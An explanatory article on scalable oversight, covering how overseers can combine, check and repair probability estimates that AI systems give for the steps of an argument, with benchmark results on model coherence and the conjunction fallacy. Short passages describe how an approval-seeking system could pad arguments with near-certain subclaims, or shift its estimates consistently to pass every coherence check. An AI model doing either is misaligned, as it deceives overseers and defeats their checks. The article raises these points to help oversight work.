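# Can human overseers coherently combine probability estimates supplied by AI systems?

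## What it means to combine probabilities coherently

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or score the output of an AI system. That output is often an argument, and the system can give each step a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The overseer must then combine these probabilities into one judgement. Probability theory determines much of how to do this, though less than people tend to expect.

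Suppose an AI system argues that a software update is safe to install. It claims that the update is safe if and only if three subclaims are true: the new code opens no security hole (probability 0.90), it does not break the programs that depend on it (0.80), and it leaves stored data intact (0.85). The overseer may approve the update only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.70. Each subclaim's probability is above 0.70, but the threshold applies to the conclusion, whose probability no one has yet estimated.

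### Why overseers receive such numbers

The probabilities are useful mainly because the overseer cannot simply inspect the update. AI systems now produce work that people cannot judge well unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. Such a project contains many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. Methods for supervising such work are called scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) agenda for research on human supervision, describes their shared idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable.

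In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each can challenge a step in the other's argument, then a step within that step, until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge to decide.

Most scalable-oversight methods aim to help a judge find errors in an AI system's argument, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws*. But people can also be uncertain about a step in which nobody has found an error, and the probabilities express this remaining doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used such probabilities in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Its top claim was that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This splits into two subclaims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more capable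 and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues proposed that language models, acting as a panel of experts, estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument. Developers would then use those estimates to calculate a probability for the top claim and consider it in deciding whether to deploy.

### The rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the three axioms of probability theory. No probability is below 0. A statement that is true by logic alone has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

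The working rules follow from these axioms and the definition of conditional probability, and one example can illustrate nearly all of them. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) imagine a person with opinions about whether two candidates, X and Y, will win elections for different seats. The person gives probability 0.3 to both winning, 0.1 to X alone, 0.2 to Y alone and 0.4 to neither. The person's probability that X wins is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and that Y wins is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

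| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement (not A) | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | X loses: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Conditional probability (B, given that A is true) | P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) | Y wins if X does: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Conjunction (A and B) | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Both win: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |
| Disjunction (A or B, or both) | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | At least one wins: 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
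| Independence (A makes no difference to B) | P(B given A) = P(B), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | Two fair coins both land heads: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The two elections are not independent. If X wins, the probability that Y wins rises from 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps because they belong to the same party. The probability that both win is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, rather than the 0.2 given by multiplying 0.4 by 0.5.

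A conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts, since every case in which both candidates win is also a case in which X wins. But the separate probabilities of two claims do not determine the probability of their conjunction. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026), a benchmark for the probabilities that AI models report, uses the exact limits: the probability of the conjunction is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, and at least their sum minus 1 (or 0, if that is negative). For 0.4 and 0.5, this allows anything from 0 to 0.4. Anyone who multiplies two probabilities without information about how the claims are related is therefore assuming independence, knowingly or not.

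### Coherence and the sure loss

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys these rules. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a minimal example of incoherence. A system assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim, and 0.6 when asked separately whether the evidence fails to support it. Either number might be reasonable by itself, but together they break the complement rule, which requires the second to be 0.3 if the first is 0.7.

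The classic argument for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, and it treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If they also give its negation 0.6, they should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. The two tickets cost $1.30 together, but exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 30 cents whether or not the claim is true. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, an opponent could buy both tickets from this person and make a guaranteed profit.

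Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose probabilities violate the axioms is open to one. On suitable assumptions about which bets count, nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose probabilities obey the axioms. De Finetti defined degrees of belief as coherent when nobody could make a Dutch book against them.

People disagree about how much the argument proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever opponent, and could even win if the opponent took the opposite side of the bets. The axioms also require probability 1 for every logical truth, so a person who is sensibly unsure about a difficult theorem counts as incoherent. An overseer only needs the handful of numbers in one argument to fit together, which is a much weaker requirement.

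Ramsey also argued, without appealing to lost money, that the choices of anyone who broke the laws of probability would depend on exactly how the options were presented, which he thought absurd. The same argument applies to approval thresholds, and Chen and Li found a clear example. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on problems whose stated facts determine an exact answer. In one problem, the correct probability was about 0.69. Jev returned 0.84 when the event was posed as a yes/no question and 0.97 when the same event was posed as a choice between two options. Chen and Li set the loss from a wrong answer at 1 and the loss from deferring at 0.10, so answering is worthwhile only at a probability of 0.90 or above. The yes/no form therefore led to deferral, while the choice form led to the answer "yes", which had an expected loss of about 0.31.

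### Coherent, calibrated and accurate

Coherence is whether probabilities are consistent with one another. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. Accuracy, as Chen and Li measure it, is how close a probability is to the correct one for the individual case, given the evidence. People often confuse these three properties, but a person can have one without the others.

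Coherent probabilities can easily be wrong. An overseer who gives every update a 0.90 probability of being safe and a 0.10 probability of being unsafe always satisfies the complement rule. But if only half of the updates are safe, the overseer is badly calibrated, and comparing the two numbers with each other will never reveal this. Kato (2026) notes more generally in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that a predictor with perfectly coherent answers passes every coherence check, no matter how little those answers reflect the truth.

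Estimates can just as easily be roughly right but incoherent. Take the event whose correct probability was about 0.69, so that its opposite has a probability of about 0.31. An adviser who says 0.70 and 0.35 is within 0.05 on both but incoherent, because the two numbers sum to 1.05. For most purposes, that adviser is still preferable to one who says 0.10 and 0.90, which are coherent but each off by almost 0.6.

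Kato constructs a case in which every answer is calibrated but every pair of answers is incoherent. A system assesses a long series of claims, half of them true. When asked whether a claim is true, it answers 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. When asked whether the claim is false, it always answers 0.5. Both kinds of answer match the frequencies, since half of the claims are false. But for each claim, the two probabilities sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Calibration guarantees coherence only on average, and here both kinds of answer average 0.5, which sum to 1. If the averages break a rule of probability, some of the answers must be miscalibrated.

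A working system can also be more accurate than another but less coherent. Chen and Li compared Jev with Kev, another model that returns probabilities, on 1,000 artificial problems with known answers. When the models had to spread probability over all the possible categories, Kev came closer to the correct values overall. When they gave probabilities for an event and its opposite in separate yes/no questions, the sum of Kev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, and the sum of Jev's by 0.09. An overseer who chose Kev for its accuracy on the category questions would therefore have got less coherent answers to the yes/no questions.

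Combining probabilities coherently ensures only that the overseer adds no errors of their own when putting the numbers together. It does not correct errors in the inputs. If the 0.80 in the software argument should have been 0.50, correct arithmetic will carry that error into the conclusion.

### Joining, pooling and updating

The correct way to combine probabilities depends on what they refer to. In the software argument, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 belong to three different subclaims, and the overseer has to *join* them to find the probability that all three are true. If three AI systems had each examined the single claim "the update is safe" and returned those same values, the overseer would have to *pool* them into one estimate. An overseer who already had an opinion about whether it was safe before reading an AI system's estimate would have to *update* that opinion on the new evidence.

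In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, a reader is 40% confident that a candidate will win, then reads a columnist who puts the probability at 80%. The table shows the result of applying the simplest version of each operation to 0.4 and 0.8, and to two estimates of 0.6.

| Operation | Question | Calculation | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two independent subclaims | How probable is it that both are true? | p × q | 0.32 | 0.36 |
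| Pooling two estimates of one claim | Which single figure represents both? | (p + q) / 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Updating one's own estimate on another's | How confident should I be now? | pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With two estimates of 0.6, joining gives a result below both inputs, averaging leaves them where they were, and updating ends above both.

The updating formula is easier to follow in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The reader starts at 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula treats the columnist's 80% as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The new odds are 8 to 3, a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73.

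In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) use the term "synergy" for a result that exceeds both starting values, and they defend it as reasonable. Two people who lean the same way for separate reasons together have more reason than either had alone. The defence depends on the reasons being separate, because if the reader and the columnist had relied on the same opinion poll, the formula would count the poll twice.

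Pooling and updating are more similar than the table suggests. Easwaran and colleagues distinguish them by purpose. A pooled figure represents the opinion of a group, and no member has to adopt it, whereas updating changes what one person believes. But the two can give the same number. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, treat averaging as one pooling rule among several and argue for multiplying when each person's estimate draws on private information. For two people, multiplying can give the same 0.73 as updating. Joining differs more from both because it involves more than one claim. Averaging the probabilities of two subclaims, as though they were two opinions about the same claim, gives 0.60 instead of 0.32. This breaks the conjunction rule because 0.60 is higher than the probability of the weaker subclaim.

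Psychologists have found tendencies that make such mix-ups likely. People tend to add and average even where the rules of probability call for multiplication, according to Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015). They also combine numerical and verbal estimates differently. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people tend to average numerical forecasts, so that 60% and 60% make 60%. When two advisers both called an event "likely", participants were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". Either response can be right, depending on whether the advisers had separate evidence, but the listener can't tell whether they did from the use of a number or a word.

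## Measuring and repairing contradictions in a set of estimates

Before joining, pooling or updating on a set of probabilities, an overseer can ask a few extra questions to check whether the numbers contradict one another. The overseer does not need to know the subject or wait to see which claims turn out true.

### Asking linked questions

The overseer asks for several probabilities that together should satisfy a rule, then checks whether they do. In the software example, they could ask for the probability that the new code opens no security hole and, separately, the probability that it opens one. They could ask for the probabilities of two subclaims and then of their conjunction. Or they could ask for the probability of one subclaim, of a second if the first is true, and of both together.

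*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten checks of this kind to language models that forecast events. Six of the checks cover most of what an overseer would want.

| Check | Ask for | Coherent answers satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
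| Addition | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Total probability | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) illustrates the last rule, which is the least familiar, with an example in which several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The probability that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. If a model gives those figures but puts the overall probability at 0.40, its estimates are inconsistent.

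Testers should ask each question in a separate session. Otherwise, a model that has already given a claim 0.70 can produce a consistent estimate for its negation by subtracting from 1. Testers also have to allow some tolerance, since rounding and chance variation cause small inconsistencies. Paleka and colleagues counted a failure only when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving 0.50 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation.

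### How coherent current AI systems are

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task that 1,451 Americans had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had estimated 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, individually ("Biden wins Ohio") and in combination ("Biden wins Ohio and Missouri"). For each of the 553 people who had done the simpler versions of the task, the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, repeated the original instructions, and let the model see only its seven most recent questions and answers.

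| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss when a claim and its negation should sum to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss when the four combinations of two claims should sum to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions rated above at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those rated above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions rated below at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
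| Share of those rated below both parts | 39.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the people and almost never made the more blatant errors. But it still gave nearly one in five conjunctions a higher probability than one of their parts, the error psychologists made famous with a puzzle about a bank teller called Linda.

GPT-5's near-perfect complements may be partly due to the order of the questions. The six questions about single states came first, so they all fit in the model's seven-answer memory, and its estimate for Biden in Ohio was still there when it answered the question about Trump in Ohio. Those answers had dropped out of the memory by the time most of the conjunctions came up. But people also answered the single-state questions together, and their complementary estimates were off by 0.248 on average. GPT-5's error rates fell further, to 12.9% of conjunctions and 14.7%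 of disjunctions, when Imannezhad and colleagues reworded the task to be about unnamed candidates in 2028, so knowledge of the real result does not explain why its error rates were low.

Language models have done worse when asked each question in a separate session. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, failed 58% of negation checks, 41% of conditional checks and 24% of conjunction checks on questions from forecasting websites.

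For *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that those ranges can form. They calculated the largest profit that a Dutch book against the answers could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to a return in either, although the first two sum to only 0.7833. An opponent who bought a third of a ticket on each range and sold a third of a ticket on the pair would be sure to gain about 1.1 cents.

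Across the 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Adding an irrelevant remark to the request, such as that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", could raise the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B about tenfold. The contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one request. An overseer who wants coherent estimates should therefore ask for them together, but should ask for them separately when testing the system.

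The most recent models do well on simple rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models broke the conjunction rule on 0% to 10% of English items. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported excellent scores for most models on rules about outcomes of a single event, for example that bitcoin is no more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. But the five models in *OptimismBench* did much worse on questions where the probability should move steadily with the strength of some factor, and their answers moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases.

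Potash's test was harder because the models had to work out an intermediate fact, such as whether a source was careful, from records in the prompt. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their own intermediate estimates by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models struggled when a conclusion rested on several linked subclaims and the prompt described the evidence in words. On those items, the gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to roughly 15 to 20 points near the middle of the scale, compared with 2 or 3 points when they had to diagnose a single fault. Arguments submitted for oversight look more like the harder items. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and wordings of the same question that drew out more reasoning made the answers neither more nor less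 coherent.

The result also depends on how one gets a probability from the model. Li and colleagues tried two ways with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. When they used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. For Jev, which returns probabilities directly, it was 0.064.

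### Moving to the nearest coherent set

If a check fails, the overseer can repair the estimates by moving them to the nearest coherent set. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 to claim A and 0.50 to not-A. The total is 0.10 too high, so subtracting half the excess from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. The overseer can score both versions by squared error, which is the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

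| | Before: 0.60 and 0.50 | After: 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.40² + 0.50² = 0.41 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| A is false | 0.60² + 0.50² = 0.61 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The total error falls whether A is true or false, so the overseer can make this repair without knowing which. If we plot the two estimates as a point on a graph, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of that line are the two possible truths. Moving the point perpendicularly onto the line brings it closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total error falls by the squared length of the move, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

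Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result for any finite list of events and any continuous proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score from stating the probabilities they believe. For every incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set scores strictly better whatever happens. For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every case. The proof extends the picture of the line to a shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. The coherent sets fill this shape, and moving a point from outside it to the nearest point in it brings the point closer to every corner. The scoring rule determines how distance is measured. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses how far the result holds under weaker assumptions,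 including for rules that do not simply add up the errors on each event.

Predd and colleagues also give an example that resembles a conjunction error. A forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another, although the first cannot happen without the second. The nearest coherent estimates, measured by squared error, are 0.75 for both events. This repair reduces the total squared error in every possible case. The error falls from 0.205 to 0.125 if both events happen, from 1.105 to 0.625 if only the second happens, and from 1.205 to 1.125 if neither does.

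The guarantee applies to the total squared error, so a single estimate can get worse. If A is true, lowering its probability from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the squared error on A from 0.16 to about 0.20, but the error on not-A falls by more. The total may also fall only slightly, by about 1% in this case. Even a small repair can change a decision when an estimate is near a threshold. If a system gives 0.72 to "the update is safe" and 0.36 to "the update is not safe", the repaired figures are 0.68 and 0.32, and the update no longer meets the 0.70 threshold for approval.

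Splitting the excess equally also treats both answers as equally reliable. An overseer who knows the system might do better. Potash examined cases where a model's direct answer differed greatly from the one implied by its intermediate estimates. The implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Paleka and colleagues tried to repair contradictions automatically with a program that took a question, generated logically related ones, put them all to GPT-4o mini, and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. The model became more coherent on the checks that the program used, but neither its coherence on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. This does not conflict with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over the whole set of questions but not a lower error on any single one. Paleka and colleagues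 kept only the adjusted answer to the original question.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Contradictions can also help show which forecasters to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters for extra, related probabilities. They used these to adjust each person's judgements, and then to weight each person by how incoherent the original judgements had been.

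Suppose one forecaster gives a claim 0.80 and its negation 0.20, while another gives 0.50 and 0.70. The simple average for the claim is 0.65. Repairing the second forecaster's figures to 0.40 and 0.60 lowers the average to 0.60. Giving the coherent forecaster three times the weight of the other then raises it to 0.70. In data from two studies, Karvetski and colleagues used this approach to improve on the simple average by up to 30%.

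*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why giving more weight to coherent judges can improve accuracy. In some tasks, such as combining pieces of evidence by the rules of probability, an incoherent answer must be partly wrong. In others, coherence is only a sign that the person knows the subject. Collins and colleagues found support for both reasons, but weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when it favoured the coherent judges most strongly.

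Incoherence is also a sign of error in AI systems. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91). Within each of Potash's seven models, the answers least consistent with the model's other estimates had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of the most coherent ones. This is partly arithmetic, because when two ways of calculating the same number give different results, at least one must be wrong. An overseer can still use incoherence to pick out doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

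Some consistency checks are much better indicators of forecasting accuracy than others. Paleka and colleagues compared failures on each check with forecasting error across models, using two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional check, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation, the easiest check to run. On the second set, models that contradicted themselves more on negation therefore tended to forecast slightly better. They also point out that part of any such correlation arises because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

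### Noise or bias

A set of answers can be incoherent because the judge's underlying opinions conflict, or because the judge reports coherent opinions with random error. Averaging repeated answers reduces random error but does not remove a real conflict.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that random error explains much of what looks irrational in people. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past episodes and counting the share in which the event occurred. For each episode there is a small probability d of misreading the memory, either taking an occurrence for a non-occurrence or the reverse. If the true share is P, the occurrences that the person reads correctly contribute (1 − d)P to the estimate, and the non-occurrences that they misread contribute d(1 − P). The average estimate is therefore

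(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, events with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get average estimates of 0.82, 0.5 and 0.18. Random misreading pulls estimates towards the middle. It can also produce conjunction errors. If A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08, their average estimates are 0.18 and 0.164, which are so close that the conjunction will often get the higher estimate by chance.

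The model is testable because the noise cancels in some combinations of estimates. Every estimate contains the same added d. In P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel. This leaves (1 − 2d) times the expression's true value, which is 0. In other combinations, one d is left over.

| Expression | True value | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|
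| P(A) + P(not A) | 1 | 1 |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | d |
| Sum over three exclusive claims, one of which must be true | 1 | 1 + d |

When Costello and Watts analysed data from two experiments, the combinations in which noise should cancel were very close to their true values, even though the individual estimates were biased. The combinations with one noise term, d, left over all showed about the same bias. Both results are hard to explain if people use a separate rule of thumb for each kind of question, because there would be no reason for the errors to cancel this closely. However, the model covers only simple probabilities, not conditional ones.

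AI systems only partly fit this account. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average, which would fit d = 0.14. But the account also predicts that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to exactly 1 on average, and Jev's summed to 1.05. Jev's contradictions were also about five times as large as the variation in its answers to identical requests could explain. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence.

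Potash separated the two sources of contradiction by asking the same questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large contradictions on average. GLM's mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging its estimates over several wordings should greatly reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist whatever the wording.

A rival account of human judgement uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how considering one question changes a person's state of mind when they consider the next. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.80 and B, considered alone, 0.30. To judge the conjunction, they consider A first because it is likelier, and with A in mind they give B a higher probability, say 0.50. The conjunction then gets 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is more than B but less than A. In the early version of this theory, people can rate a conjunction above its less probable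 part but never above its more probable one.

People quite often rate a conjunction as more probable than either of its parts, as the participants in Huang and colleagues' election study did. The researchers therefore added sampling and noise to the quantum model. Imannezhad and colleagues report that the new version predicted the participants' judgements better than the Bayesian sampler, a model related to Costello and Watts's. The simplest noise model also cannot easily explain one of the election results. If people read their memories entirely at random (d = 0.5), their estimates for the four combinations of two claims would average 0.5 each and sum to 2, which is 1 too high, but the participants' sums were off by 1.25 on average.

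Imannezhad and colleagues think that GPT-5 resembles the early quantum model, since it made only the milder errors and its probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1. They also found that the personas with more conjunction errors had more disjunction errors (a correlation of 0.97, against 0.03 in people), as that model predicts. But the addition rule may explain the correlation more simply. If a judge gives A 0.70, B 0.30 and "A and B" 0.35, the rule makes "A or B" 0.65. The conjunction is then 0.05 above B, and the disjunction is 0.05 below A. Anyone who obeys the rule will make the two errors together and to the same extent, and GPT-5's error rates were almost identical, at 18.8% and 18.7%. Imannezhad and colleagues caution that the correlation might only reflect how rare GPT-5's errors were.

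### Passing the test without being right

A system can pass every coherence check and still be useless, because coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 and each label's negation 2/3, regardless of the input.

Overconfidence can also hide contradictions, because probabilities of 1 for each step and for the whole question are consistent with each other (1 × 1 = 1). In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions. The model should never be more confident about a whole question than about its second step with the first answer supplied. The model's directly reported confidence was almost always close to 1 and broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. Matta and colleagues then posed each question 16 times and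 measured confidence as the share of matching answers. This measure matched the model's accuracy much better, but it broke the rule on 31% of questions.

Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using Dutch-book losses as a training objective, with an adversary that searches for contradictions. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy such a measure without forecasting any better. Answering 0.50 to everything passes the negation and total-probability checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.50 × 0.50 is not 0.50, so using a wide range of checks makes such tricks harder. But no range of checks can catch a system that shifts its estimates consistently. If the honest estimate that the update breaks no other programs is 0.80, a system that reports 0.95, gives the negation 0.05 and adjusts its other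 answers to match will pass every check.

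## Combining subclaims into one conclusion

Suppose the overseer has checked the three probabilities in the software argument (0.90 for no security hole, 0.80 for breaking no other programs and 0.85 for leaving stored data intact) and found no contradictions. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all three are true is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.612.

The threshold for approval is 0.70, so the overseer should reject the update. But an overseer will approve it if they average the three probabilities (0.85), go by the weakest subclaim (0.80), or only check that each subclaim is above 0.70.

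### The product and the average

Among 1,000 updates with these probabilities, about 900 open no security hole. Of those 900, 80% (720) also break no other programs, and 85% of those 720 (612) also leave the data intact. The other 388 updates are unsafe in at least one way. An overseer who puts the probability of safety at 0.85 expects only 150 unsafe updates.

The correct figure would change if the subclaims were related, but 0.85 would still break the conjunction rule, because the least likely subclaim has a probability of 0.80. Averaging unequal probabilities always breaks this rule, because the average is higher than the lowest of them.

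The gap widens as an argument gets longer. The table shows the conclusion's probability when every subclaim has a probability of 0.90, and the probability each subclaim would need for the conclusion to reach 0.70.

| Independent subclaims | Average | Product | Needed from each to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.965 |
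| 20 | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.982 |

With ten such subclaims, the conclusion is probably false even though every step looks solid.

Averaging also makes the answer depend on how the AI system divides up its argument. Suppose the probability that the update breaks no other programs is 0.30 instead of 0.80. The average is then 0.68, just below the threshold. If the system adds a fourth requirement that the update certainly meets, the average rises to 0.76 and the update passes. The product is 0.23 with or without the addition. If overseers average, a system trained to win their approval could win it more often by padding its arguments with near-certain subclaims.

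### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiments on conjunctions. Participants read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

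Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Yet 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice how the two statements were related when both were on the same list. They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the relation obvious.

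| Version of the Linda problem | People | Committed the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements (undergraduates) | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements (doctoral students in decision science) | 32 | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
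| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman also gave 58 students an argument for each answer. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of the students.

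They attribute the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by how well a case matches a stereotype. Linda does not seem like a bank teller, and adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers left out the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

Subject experts also judged a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. In one problem, doctors ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five problems of this type, an average of 91% of the doctors' rankings put the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

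Professional forecasters made a similar error in 1982. One group typically gave a 0.14% probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group typically gave a 0.47% probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The invasion supplied a believable cause, and the more detailed forecast seemed over three times as likely.

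An AI system's argument could mislead an overseer in the same way. Adding another subclaim that has to be true makes the argument look more complete, as does adding evidence for a subclaim, but only the evidence can rightly raise the probability of the conclusion.

### Whether people misread the question

Some critics think participants gave sensible answers to a different question from the one the researchers meant. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", "bank teller" might suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors whether they had made a similar assumption. Sixty said they had taken each symptom to be one the patient had, but not necessarily the only one.

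Researchers have also tested whether people misunderstand how the two parts of a conjunction fit together. In 1980, 93 people ranked the likelihood of possible outcomes if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set". The researchers then showed 56 other people some possible match results and asked which outcomes each result fitted. Nearly all of them interpreted the outcomes in the standard way.

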